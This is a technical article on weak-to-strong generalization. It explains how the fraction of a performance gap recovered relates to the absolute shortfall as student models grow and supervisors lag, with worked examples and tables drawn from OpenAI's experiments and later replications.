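# How the fraction of a performance gap closed changes as models grow and supervisors fall behind

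## What the fraction measures and how it relates to the absolute shortfall

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Most current methods rely on human judgement at some point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't check what a model does, their ratings will contain mistakes, and it is hard to predict what the model will learn from them.

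*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could confidently say whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. One group of methods, called scalable oversight, aims to help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system correctly, for example by having two models argue opposite sides. Another group works with flawed supervision and aims to train a capable model that ends up better than the labels it learned from.

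Researchers in both families often report progress as the fraction of a performance gap that a method closes, where the gap runs from a weak starting point to a strong reference point. This puts very different tasks on a common scale, but it leaves out the size of the gap, which tends to widen when models become more capable and their supervisors don't. A method that closes 80% of the gap at every model size can therefore leave a growing absolute shortfall.

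### The three-model experiment

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to study weak supervision without waiting for a superhuman model. They put a small language model in the human's place and let it supervise a large one. The experiment has three steps:

1. Create the weak supervisor. The researchers take a small pretrained model and finetune it (continue its training on one narrow task) with correct labels for half of the training examples. The small model then labels the other half, and some of its labels are wrong.
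2. Train the strong student. The researchers finetune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. The student gets no other information about which answers are right.
3. Train the strong ceiling. The researchers finetune another copy of the large model, this time on correct labels.

The researchers then give all three models the same test and score it against the correct answers. The weak supervisor's score is the floor. The score of the large model trained on correct labels is the strong ceiling, which represents what that model can do on the task when supervision doesn't limit it.

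It isn't obvious that the student should beat its supervisor, because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and a student that reproduced them perfectly would make all of the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers hope that a large pretrained model already represents the task well. The weak labels would then only have to indicate which task the researchers mean, which they can do even if they are wrong fairly often.

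To measure where the student ends up between imitation and full ability, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Later papers still use this definition. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same three steps and formula, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used PGR as the score that AI agents tried to raise when researching the problem.

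Measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, so PGR exists only for tasks that people or some other reliable source can already judge. The ceiling is also the result of one training run with one method, and a student can exceed it. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a filtered set of answers and then on contrasts between good and bad solutions. On the harder problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, this student beat the same model finetuned on the reference solutions, so its PGR would be above 1. Some students score below their own supervisors, which makes their PGR negative.

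### From the fraction to the shortfall

PGR is one case of a more general measure. Write F for the floor, C for the ceiling and A for the score that a method achieves. The gap is G = C − F, and the gap-closed fraction is

f = (A − F) / (C − F)

Studies calculate the fraction the same way but differ in what they use as floor and ceiling. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trains a small language model on its own verified solutions to string-editing puzzles and sets the ceiling at a perfect score. The fraction is then "headroom closed", the gain divided by the distance from the starting rate to 100%. Work on reconstructing a model's internal activations uses "loss recovered", where the gap is the increase in loss from deleting the activations.

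Rearranging the definition gives A = F + fG. The absolute shortfall S is the ceiling minus the achieved score, so

S = C − A = C − F − fG = (1 − f) × G

If the fraction of the gap closed, f, is constant, the shortfall S grows in proportion to the gap G. To keep the shortfall fixed, the unrecovered share, 1 − f, must equal S/G, so it has to halve each time the gap doubles. A method that starts at f = 0.5 needs 0.75 after one doubling, 0.875 after two and about 0.94 after three.

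The fraction can rise at a wide range of rates slower than that schedule requires, and the shortfall will still grow. So a fraction that rises with model size doesn't show whether students are catching up with their ceilings unless we also know how fast the gap grew.

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60% on a test and the large student model's ceiling is 70%. With f = 0.5, the student scores 65%, 5 points short of its ceiling. If a much larger model with a ceiling of 90% replaces the student and the supervisor stays the same, the gap grows from 10 points to 30.

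| Ceiling | Fraction f | Student's score | Shortfall | Student's error | Student's error ÷ ceiling's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 65% | 5 points | 35% | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 75% | 15 points | 25% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 81% | 9 points | 19% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 85% | 5 points | 15% | 1.5 |

If the fraction stays the same, the shortfall triples from 5 points to 15. Raising the fraction to 0.7 still leaves the student 9 points short, and the fraction must reach 0.83 to bring the shortfall back to 5.

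The larger student is still better than the smaller one in every row. At f = 0.5, its error is 25%, compared with 35% for the smaller student. But it does worse relative to the same model trained on correct labels. The ceiling's error falls from 30% to 10%, so the student goes from making 1.17 times as many mistakes as its ceiling to making 2.5 times as many. Even the larger student that keeps the shortfall at 5 points makes 1.5 times as many mistakes as its ceiling. Keeping the ratio at 1.17 would require a fraction of about 0.94.

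### When each quantity matters

The student's total error has two parts. One is the ceiling's own error, the mistakes that the large model makes even with correct labels. The other is the shortfall, the additional mistakes that come with weak supervision:

student's error = (100% − C) + (1 − f) × G

In the example with the 70% ceiling, the two parts are 30 points and 5 points, so weak supervision accounts for a seventh of the student's mistakes. With the 90% ceiling and the same fraction, they are 10 points and 15 points. The student makes fewer mistakes overall, but weak supervision is now the main source of them, accounting for 60%.

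Which of these numbers matters depends on the question. If the test is to decide whether pieces of code are dangerous, a person who has to run the code cares about the student's own error, and the larger student is an improvement for them even at f = 0.5. But people tend to give more consequential work to more capable models, so the error rate they can tolerate also falls. Burns and colleagues write that aligning superhuman models in high-stakes settings will take "an extremely high degree of trust and reliability", and that strong benchmark results alone won't provide it. Neither 65% nor 85% is close to meeting a fixed requirement such as one miss in ten thousand, whatever fraction of the gap was closed.

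The shortfall is more useful than the fraction for deciding where to put effort. It measures how many mistakes better supervision could remove without any change to the underlying model. It is also roughly the number of test points a developer loses by having only weak supervision. If that loss grows with every generation of models, developers will have more and more reason to get the performance some other way if they can, and that way may be less safe.

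The fraction is most useful for comparing gains from different starting points. For a single pair of models on a single task, F and C are constants, so the fraction ranks methods exactly as their raw scores do and adds only a scale. Strozzi wanted to know whether self-training had helped most on the type of puzzle the model was worst at. Raw gains would have been misleading, because a type that starts lower tends to gain more points for the same effort. A rise from 40% to 55% is 15 points and closes a quarter of the headroom, while a rise from 80% to 90% is 10 points and closes half of it. Strozzi didn't completely trust the normalisation, so the design includes a control group, another puzzle type with a similarly low start, in case low starters also close more headroom for some unrelated reason.

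An absolute measure can improve while a relative one gets worse, even when the models stay the same. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of the experiment in which all the models are linear regressions. It expresses PGR as the reduction in error from supervisor to student, divided by the reduction from supervisor to ceiling. When label noise is the main source of error, the errors of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all shrink as the supervisor gets more labelled examples. Yet in the simulations PGR can fall, because it depends on the student's error relative to those of the supervisor and the ceiling, which are also shrinking.

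Dong and colleagues use a ratio of errors alongside PGR. They divide the error of the strong model when it trains directly on the small set of labelled examples by the error of the student that learns from the weak supervisor. A value below 1 means that the developer would have done better to train the strong model directly on the labelled examples. PGR doesn't show this, because a student may recover much of the gap and still have a higher error than the directly trained model.

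### A larger student, a better supervisor, or both

"Scaling" can mean three different changes to the experiment, and each of them does something different to the gap.

If the student grows while the supervisor stays the same, the floor is fixed and the ceiling rises, so the gap widens, as in the table above. The shortfall grows unless the fraction rises fast enough to offset the wider gap.

If the supervisor improves while the student stays the same, the floor rises towards a fixed ceiling, so the shortfall shrinks even at a constant fraction. With a ceiling of 90% and f = 0.5, raising the supervisor from 60% to 80% lifts the student from 75% to 85% and cuts its shortfall from 15 points to 5. The fraction can also fall when the supervisor improves, even if the student does no worse. A student that scores 85% under both supervisors has a shortfall of 5 points each time, but its fraction drops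 from 0.83 to 0.5 because the gap between supervisor and ceiling has narrowed from 30 points to 10.

If both models grow, whether the gap widens depends on which score rises faster. If the supervisor goes from 60% to 80% while the ceiling goes from 70% to 90%, the gap stays at 10 points, and a constant fraction of 0.5 keeps the shortfall at 5 points. If the supervisor reaches only 70%, the gap doubles to 20 points, and the shortfall at the same fraction doubles to 10.

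Burns and colleagues plot their results so that readers can separate the effect of a larger student from that of a better supervisor. The horizontal axis shows student size, and each supervisor has its own line. Following one line to the right shows what happens when the student grows under a fixed supervisor, while comparing lines at a single student size shows the effect of a better supervisor. Moving right and to a stronger supervisor's line shows what happens when both grow. The distinction matters because a larger student raised the fraction on language benchmarks but lowered it on chess puzzles.

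Human supervision of AI systems is probably closest to the case where the student grows and the supervisor stays fixed, because unaided human ability changes little from one generation of models to the next. Tools that help people judge, including other models, improve the supervisor's performance too, so both sides grow. Whether the gap then widens is an empirical question.

Researchers also use "gap" more loosely, often to mean the difference in training compute between a supervisor and a student. Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into each model, and it spans seven orders of magnitude across the models in the OpenAI experiments. G is a difference in test scores instead. A student with ten thousand times the compute of its supervisor can have a G of 30 points on one task and almost zero on another.

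### Units

Shifting or stretching the measurement scale doesn't change the fraction, so error rates give the same fraction as accuracies, and percentages the same as proportions. Other changes of unit do affect it and can turn a flat trend into a falling one.

The first two rows of the table both have f = 0.5, but their fractions differ if performance is measured in log odds instead of accuracy. A score of 60% means 1.5 right answers for every wrong one, 70% means 2.3 and 90% means 9. Elo ratings in chess follow the logarithm of such odds. On that kind of scale, the student under the 70% ceiling has closed 0.48 of the gap and the student under the 90% ceiling only 0.39. Neither scale is the true one. The steps from 60% to 65% and from 90% to 95% are equal in accuracy, but the second is larger in log odds. That seems right if halving the number of mistakes is an achievement of about the same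 size wherever one starts.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, scored its models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A PGR of 0.5 may describe quite different students depending on whether it is calculated from ROC AUC or from accuracy.

Accuracy also has limits at both ends. In the OpenAI language tasks, each question has two possible answers, which are equally common, so guessing scores 50%. If the supervisor does at least as well as guessing, the gap between it and a perfect ceiling is at most 50 points, and closing half the gap leaves a shortfall of at most 25 points. Once the ceiling is close to 100%, making the student larger no longer widens the gap. Ratings and compute have no upper limit. If a gap in ratings keeps growing and a method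 closes a constant fraction of it, the shortfall grows without bound.

A constant fraction is therefore a less serious result on an accuracy benchmark than on an open-ended scale. The choice of unit can also change how serious the remaining gap looks. In OpenAI's reconstruction of GPT-4's activations, the fraction of loss recovered was high, but the remaining shortfall was large when measured in training compute.

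### Small gaps

The fraction has the gap G in its denominator, so any error in the student's measured score is divided by G. An error of 1 point in the score changes the fraction by about 0.03 when the gap is 30 points, and by 0.1 when the gap is 10.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a typical case, in which a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a ceiling of 0.898 has a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. These numbers imply a gap of about 0.21 between the floor and the ceiling. Dividing 0.009 by that gap gives almost exactly 0.042, so an uncertainty of about one percentage point in accuracy becomes about four points in PGR. The match suggests that the reported PGR uncertainty covers only the student's score. The floor and ceiling are also noisy measurements, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

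The fraction (PGR) stops being informative when the gap is very small. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), Mistral 7B supervises the slightly larger Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the supervisor scores 0.116 and the ceiling is 0.126. Plain training on the weak labels gives a student with an accuracy of 0.092 and a PGR of −2.43. Giving more weight to labels that the supervisor repeats consistently raises accuracy by only 3.2 points, to 0.124, but raises the PGR to 0.85. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of about 12% has a standard error of one point, which is as large as the entire gap.

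The same pair of models shows a milder version of this effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The floor is 0.579 and the ceiling is 0.609, and filtering out uncertain labels raises the student from 0.588 to 0.603. Because the gap is only 3 points, this 1.5-point gain lifts PGR from 0.31 to 0.79, and the fractions alone would make the improvement look much larger than it is.

When the supervisor scores above the ceiling, the denominator turns negative and the fraction loses its meaning. This happened with the same models on a test of everyday moral judgement, where the supervisor scored 0.894, the ceiling 0.865 and the student 0.669. These scores give a PGR of about 7.8, even though the student did far worse than both the supervisor and the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves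 their table cells blank.

Researchers have avoided the problem in a few ways. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, which left almost no gap to recover. Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large, and also required the weak one to do better than guessing. Yang and colleagues report test accuracies instead of PGR.

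Burns and colleagues summarise their language tasks by the median PGR so that a few tasks with tiny gaps can't dominate the result. The identity S = (1 − f) × G holds for each task separately but generally fails for medians, so the median fraction and the median gap don't determine the median shortfall. Calculating how far the students fell short requires the accuracies themselves.

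## Language benchmarks: the fraction rises with the student's size

The idea that larger students might recover a larger fraction of the gap comes from the language experiments of Burns and colleagues. They turned 22 public datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into several question-and-answer pairs, and the model judged whether each answer was correct.

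All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset. Their pretraining compute spanned a factor of about ten million. To turn a model into a classifier, the researchers replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that had two outputs. The supervisors' labels were probabilities, such as "70% yes", instead of plain answers. Students went through these labels twice, and the researchers decided when to stop training by measuring agreement with the weak labels on held-out questions, without using the correct answers.

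The researchers chose their training settings using only smaller models and eight of the datasets, holding out GPT-4 and most of the datasets. The results for the largest student matter most for the trend, and they probably don't come from adjusting the method until it worked on that student.

### How much the students recovered

With plain finetuning on weak labels, PGR was positive for almost every pair of models. Students recovered over 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors that had many orders of magnitude less compute. The median PGR across tasks rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The same study found that PGR did not rise with student size on chess puzzles or in reward modelling.

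One could easily have expected the opposite, since a larger student has more capacity to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

The paper gives two numbers for wide gaps that seem to conflict. In the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. In the results section, the median is about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two numbers probably refer to different supervisors. GPT-2 itself wasn't among the models, so "GPT-2-level" describes some member of the family, and the smallest member may well be weaker. If so, it should give the lower number, since PGR rises with supervisor size.

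This explanation is incomplete, because the paper gives nearly 80% for both descriptions once it adds the confidence loss described below. Either that method closes about the same fraction of the gap with both supervisors, or the introduction uses the term loosely. An appendix reports around 0.2 for plain finetuning and around 0.8 with the confidence loss, which fits the results section. For the widest gap, 20–25% is the safer figure for plain finetuning.

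### The confidence loss

Plain finetuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss. For a question x, write f(x) for the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) for the supervisor's. Training then works as follows:

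1. The student gives its current probability for each question in a batch.
2. The algorithm picks a threshold t so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it.
3. It rounds the probabilities above t to 1 and the others to 0. The rounded answer is f̂_t(x).
4. It updates the student to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one measured against the supervisor's label and one against the student's own rounded answer.

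The formula is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

CE stands for cross-entropy, which measures how badly a predicted probability fits a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂_t(x).

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Plain finetuning pulls the student down towards 30%. If the student's answer rounds to 1, the blended target is 65% with α = 0.5 and 82.5% with α = 0.75, so in the second case training makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement. When α is at least 0.5, the target never falls on the supervisor's side of 50% if the two disagree.

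An untrained classifier's answers are close to arbitrary, so α starts at zero and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels.

When the gap between student and supervisor was widest, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the entire performance gap, even with the smallest supervisors. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students, and it did not help on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

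Some of this size pattern may come from the settings. When using the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues let α rise to 0.75 for the largest students but only to 0.5 for the rest, so the largest students also differed in method. PGR rose with size under plain finetuning too, where all students were trained the same way, so the basic trend doesn't depend on the difference in α. But that difference might affect how steeply PGR rose when the confidence loss was used.

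The threshold also uses the fact that half of the answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues found that this balancing had little effect for most models and datasets but made a significant difference in a few cases. It is practical only when there are few possible answers. Yang and colleagues point out that the method doesn't naturally extend to open-ended tasks, such as writing out a solution to a math problem. Plain finetuning can also fail on such tasks. When Yang and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to supervise the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MATH, the student scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%.

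In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support for rewarding confidence. Their analysis suggests that, with the usual cross-entropy objective, more confident predictions help a student beat its teacher. They also tested reverse cross-entropy, a different loss with a similar effect, and it consistently improved their students.

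### Copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues explain the gains partly by how much the student imitates its supervisor. They measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer, both overall and separately for questions the supervisor got right and wrong. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that students were copying some of its mistakes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This trend remained when the researchers used cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers.

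On yes-or-no questions, this measurement is closely tied to accuracy. If the supervisor is wrong, a student that disagrees must be right. Write w for the supervisor's accuracy, r for the share of its correct answers that the student repeats and m for the share of its mistakes that the student copies. Then

student's accuracy = w × r + (1 − w) × (1 − m)

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy and a student repeats 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 70% of its mistakes, the student scores 57% + 12% = 69%, and the two agree on 85% of questions. A larger student that still repeats 95% of the correct answers but only half of the mistakes scores 77%.

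Larger students score higher under the same supervisor, so they must be copying fewer of its mistakes, keeping more of its correct answers, or both. The agreement data show that they copy fewer mistakes, but not why they do.

They also found that in the settings where the confidence loss worked best, agreement between student and supervisor fell below the student's accuracy. By the formula, this happens on a two-answer test exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

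An experiment by Burns and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer, so the student could match the label just by reading it. Average PGR fell from its usual level of about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The models and the supervisor's mistakes were the same as before, so the gains depend on those mistakes being hard for the student to reproduce. This is one reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to models that predict people well.

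The fraction may also rise because larger models need less teaching. For the largest models in the study, a prompt with five worked examples was competitive with full finetuning on many tasks, while prompting did poorly for most smaller models.

A student's internal activations may also represent the right answer better than its outputs do. On a subset of the tasks, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the models' activations, using correct labels. Its accuracy averaged 72% on the original pretrained models and 78% on models already finetuned on weak labels, while full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. The 78% was also noticeably better than the accuracy of the weakly trained students' own answers. Those students seem to have lost some accuracy by copying mistakes from the weak labels in their outputs.

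### Did the shortfall shrink?

Although PGR rose, the gap widened too, so the shortfall could have grown or shrunk. For plain finetuning under the smallest supervisor, it almost certainly grew from the smallest student to the largest. The largest student, GPT-4, recovered about 25% of its gap, so it fell short by about 75%. A smaller student can't fall short by more than its entire gap unless it does worse than its supervisor, which almost none did. GPT-4's shortfall could therefore be smaller only if its gap was less than about a third wider than the smaller student's. That is very unlikely when the smaller student is just above the supervisor's size, because its gap is small. It is possible between neighbouring sizes near the top, where ceilings may have levelled off.

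With the confidence loss, the answer is less clear but more encouraging. For the largest student, the loss cut the shortfall from about 75% of the gap to about 20%. If a smaller student recovers 25% of its gap and a larger one recovers 80%, the larger student has the smaller shortfall as long as its gap is less than 3.75 times as large. The shortfall may well have fallen over part of the range. These estimates are rough because they are based on median fractions, and they won't hold for every dataset.

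The remaining gap was still substantial when measured in model generations. GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and the confidence loss performed close to a GPT-3.5-level model, so even with the best method, weak supervision set performance back by roughly one generation on these tasks.

Saturation probably explains part of the rise in the fraction. Once the ceiling levels off, every further gain by the student raises PGR without being offset by a higher ceiling. Some of these tasks level off early. EleutherAI dropped OpenBookQA (a set of science questions) and three of the ethics datasets, all from OpenAI's list, because all its models had near-perfect scores on them. Its larger model had 8 billion parameters, which corresponds to about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute by EleutherAI's rough estimate of GPT-4's size.

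But saturation can raise the fraction only if the student keeps improving too. The fraction can also rise when the ceiling isn't near 100%, as an experiment with openly available models from 2025 shows.

### Replications with open models

EleutherAI tested one pair of models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a meaningful gap. This is good evidence that the basic effect isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, particularly since the supervisor and student came from different developers. But a single pair can't show whether the fraction changes with size.

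The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided t-test on the differences gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. The number of wins looks like stronger evidence than either test, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 21 only about 1.3% of the time. This is probably because many of the wins were small and some of the losses were larger. EleutherAI considers the results weak evidence of a small benefit. It also estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's plot, and the confidence loss made little difference in that region of OpenAI's results either. The two studies are therefore compatible, but this replication did not test the jump to nearly 80%.

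*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends EleutherAI's set-up to 12 pairs, with supervisors of 1–3 billion parameters and students of 7–9 billion. Across 15 tasks, the supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The PGR was therefore about 0.46, and the students fell 3.8 points short of the ceiling. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied only about 28% of those mistakes.

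The study's range of sizes is too narrow to test the trend, but its students gained more on tasks where their answers initially differed more from the supervisor's, even after the analysis controlled for the accuracy gap between them. A separate comparison of 130 models found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so students may gain less if they and their supervisors both improve. OpenAI's finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes is compatible with that comparison because it applies to a growing student and a fixed supervisor.

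*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest test of student size. Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled the sentiment of Amazon reviews for two larger students, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The reviews were written by different people than those in its training data, which made its labels less reliable. PGR rose from 30% to 50% with the larger student, as in OpenAI's results, but the shortfall also grew, from 3.1 to 4.7 points. The larger student would have needed a PGR of 67% to keep the shortfall at 3.1 points. Its ceiling was 75.7%, so saturation doesn't explain the rise in PGR. The confidence loss was no better than plain finetuning for either student, with PGRs of 17.6% and 48.0%.

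In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a grid of much smaller models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models generated answers to multiple-choice questions instead of using a yes-or-no classifier. The table shows their results for plain finetuning with the 410-million-parameter supervisor, alongside the results of Jeon and colleagues. ARC contains school science questions, and QuaRTz contains questions about cause and effect. The PGRs and shortfalls are calculated from the reported accuracies.

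| Task | Student's size | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (Jeon and colleagues) | 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 0.50 | 4.7 |
| ARC (Agrawal and colleagues) | 1B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 31.0% | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| ARC | 1.4B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 0.49 | 2.6 |
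| ARC | 2.8B | 28.0% | 31.2% | 35.9% | 0.40 | 4.7 |
| QuaRTz (Agrawal and colleagues) | 1B | 59.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% | −0.75 | 7.1 |
| QuaRTz | 1.4B | 59.7% | 56.3% | 68.8% | −0.36 | 12.5 |
| QuaRTz | 2.8B | 58.3% | 55.7% | 73.4% | −0.17 | 17.6 |

On ARC the fraction shows no clear trend, though the shortfall more than doubles. The gaps are only 3 to 8 points and the supervisor scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the differences in the fraction are probably noise.

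In the QuaRTz rows, PGR rises from −0.75 to −0.17 even though the students don't improve. They stay around 56%, a few points below their supervisor, while the ceiling rises by 10 points. PGR moves closer to zero because a roughly constant shortfall is divided by a larger gap. Judged only by the slope of PGR, this result would look like support for OpenAI's trend.

These students may be too small to know much about the tasks before finetuning, which would fit OpenAI's explanation that weak labels bring out abilities already learned in pretraining. It would also make the Pythia results weak evidence about models of GPT-4's size. The largest student in this grid has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest supervisor, and Jeon and colleagues' largest student has 28 times as many as its supervisor. OpenAI covered a much wider range.

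Evidence on the supervisor's size is more mixed than in OpenAI's results. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares GPT-2 and the stronger Qwen-1.8B as supervisors of the same 14-billion-parameter student. On SciQ, a set of science questions, plain finetuning gives a PGR of about 0.45 with either supervisor, but the shortfall is 15.5 points with GPT-2 and 5.3 with Qwen-1.8B. On CosmosQA, a reading test, PGR is 0.21 with both, and the shortfall drops from 17.7 points to 8.4. PGR rises with the better supervisor only on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where it goes from 0.04 to 0.18.

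The confidence loss also reversed OpenAI's pattern in this study on BoolQ, hurting the student when the gap with its supervisor was wider and helping when it was narrower. It lowered the student's accuracy to 62.2% with GPT-2 as supervisor, below GPT-2's 64.9%, but raised it from 80.9% to 82.5% with Qwen-1.8B. One plausible reason is that the method reinforces whatever the student has learned by the time α rises, so it helps only if the student is already mostly right.

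### The amount of weak supervision

All the finetuning experiments above used a limited number of weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which follows OpenAI's protocol, uses at most 20,000 examples per task, and the supervisor labels only half of them. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a plainly finetuned student should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

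The short training runs showed signs of this. On the language tasks with large gaps between supervisor and student, students often reached their best accuracy and then got worse as they continued to fit the weak labels. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points with plain finetuning and about 5 with the confidence loss, but finding that point requires correct answers, so this isn't a usable method.

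Research on distillation, in which one model learns from another's predicted probabilities, covers much longer training runs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) varied the training data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (word fragments). Students outperformed smaller teachers only when the data was limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites this result to support its theory that the gain is largest with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples, and notes that the student loses its advantage even when it is much larger than the teacher.

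The outcome also depends on how the student is tested. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of teachers and students during pretraining, training each on 50 billion tokens. Smaller teachers still improved larger students on unfamiliar kinds of text and on downstream tasks. On text like the training data, however, the 8-billion-parameter student got worse with every smaller teacher. Weak supervision was less useful to larger students than to smaller ones here, the opposite of what OpenAI found after two passes over a small set of labels.

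## Chess puzzles and reward modelling: the fraction falls or stays low

Burns and colleagues found that, under a fixed supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller fraction of the gap on chess puzzles, the opposite of their language result. The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess, and the task is to name the best first move. Each model receives the position as the list of moves that led to it, the same format as the chess games in its pretraining data, and answers by writing a move. The supervisor's label is its top-ranked move, without probabilities.

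The supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and then labelled another 50,000 for the students. The students trained on these labels for five epochs, and the researchers tested all the models on 5,000 further puzzles.

### A rising ceiling and a flat student

With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and student accuracy hardly changed with student size. Better supervisors raised PGR substantially, to above 40% for some pairs with a small gap in training compute.

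The fraction can fall without the students getting any worse. Suppose a student always beats its supervisor by 4 points, whatever its size. If its ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, PGR is 0.4 and the student falls 6 points short of the ceiling. If a much larger student has a ceiling 40 points above the supervisor, PGR is 0.1 and the shortfall is 36 points. The chess curves have roughly this shape. The ceiling rises with size while the students' accuracy flattens out, so larger students miss most of the gain their higher ceiling makes possible. Burns and colleagues add that accuracy may even start to decline for the largest students.

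As on the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less, but disagreeing helps less in chess. A position usually has dozens of legal moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play another bad one.

PGR also doesn't account for how well the large model plays without finetuning. OpenAI's models had seen many games in pretraining, and the larger ones could already solve some puzzles when prompted with the moves. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did before finetuning. Their PGR could still be positive, because it is measured from the supervisor's score, but the developer would have got better results by not finetuning on the weak labels.

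The fraction also fell in a small image-recognition experiment in the same study. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear classifiers on top of two stronger vision models that had learned from unlabelled images. The stronger student scored higher, but its PGR was lower and its shortfall was more than three times as large.

But on chess puzzles the fraction doesn't always fall. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained openly available models on Lichess puzzles, using the smallest model of each family as the supervisor. They report the share of the improvement over an untrained student that each method recovers, so the PGRs in the table are recalculated from their accuracies, with the supervisor's score as the floor.

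| Task and supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet (Burns and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| Images, AlexNet | ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 | 10.7 |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 15.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B | 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 16.2 |
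| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B | 4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 0.68 | 9.3 |
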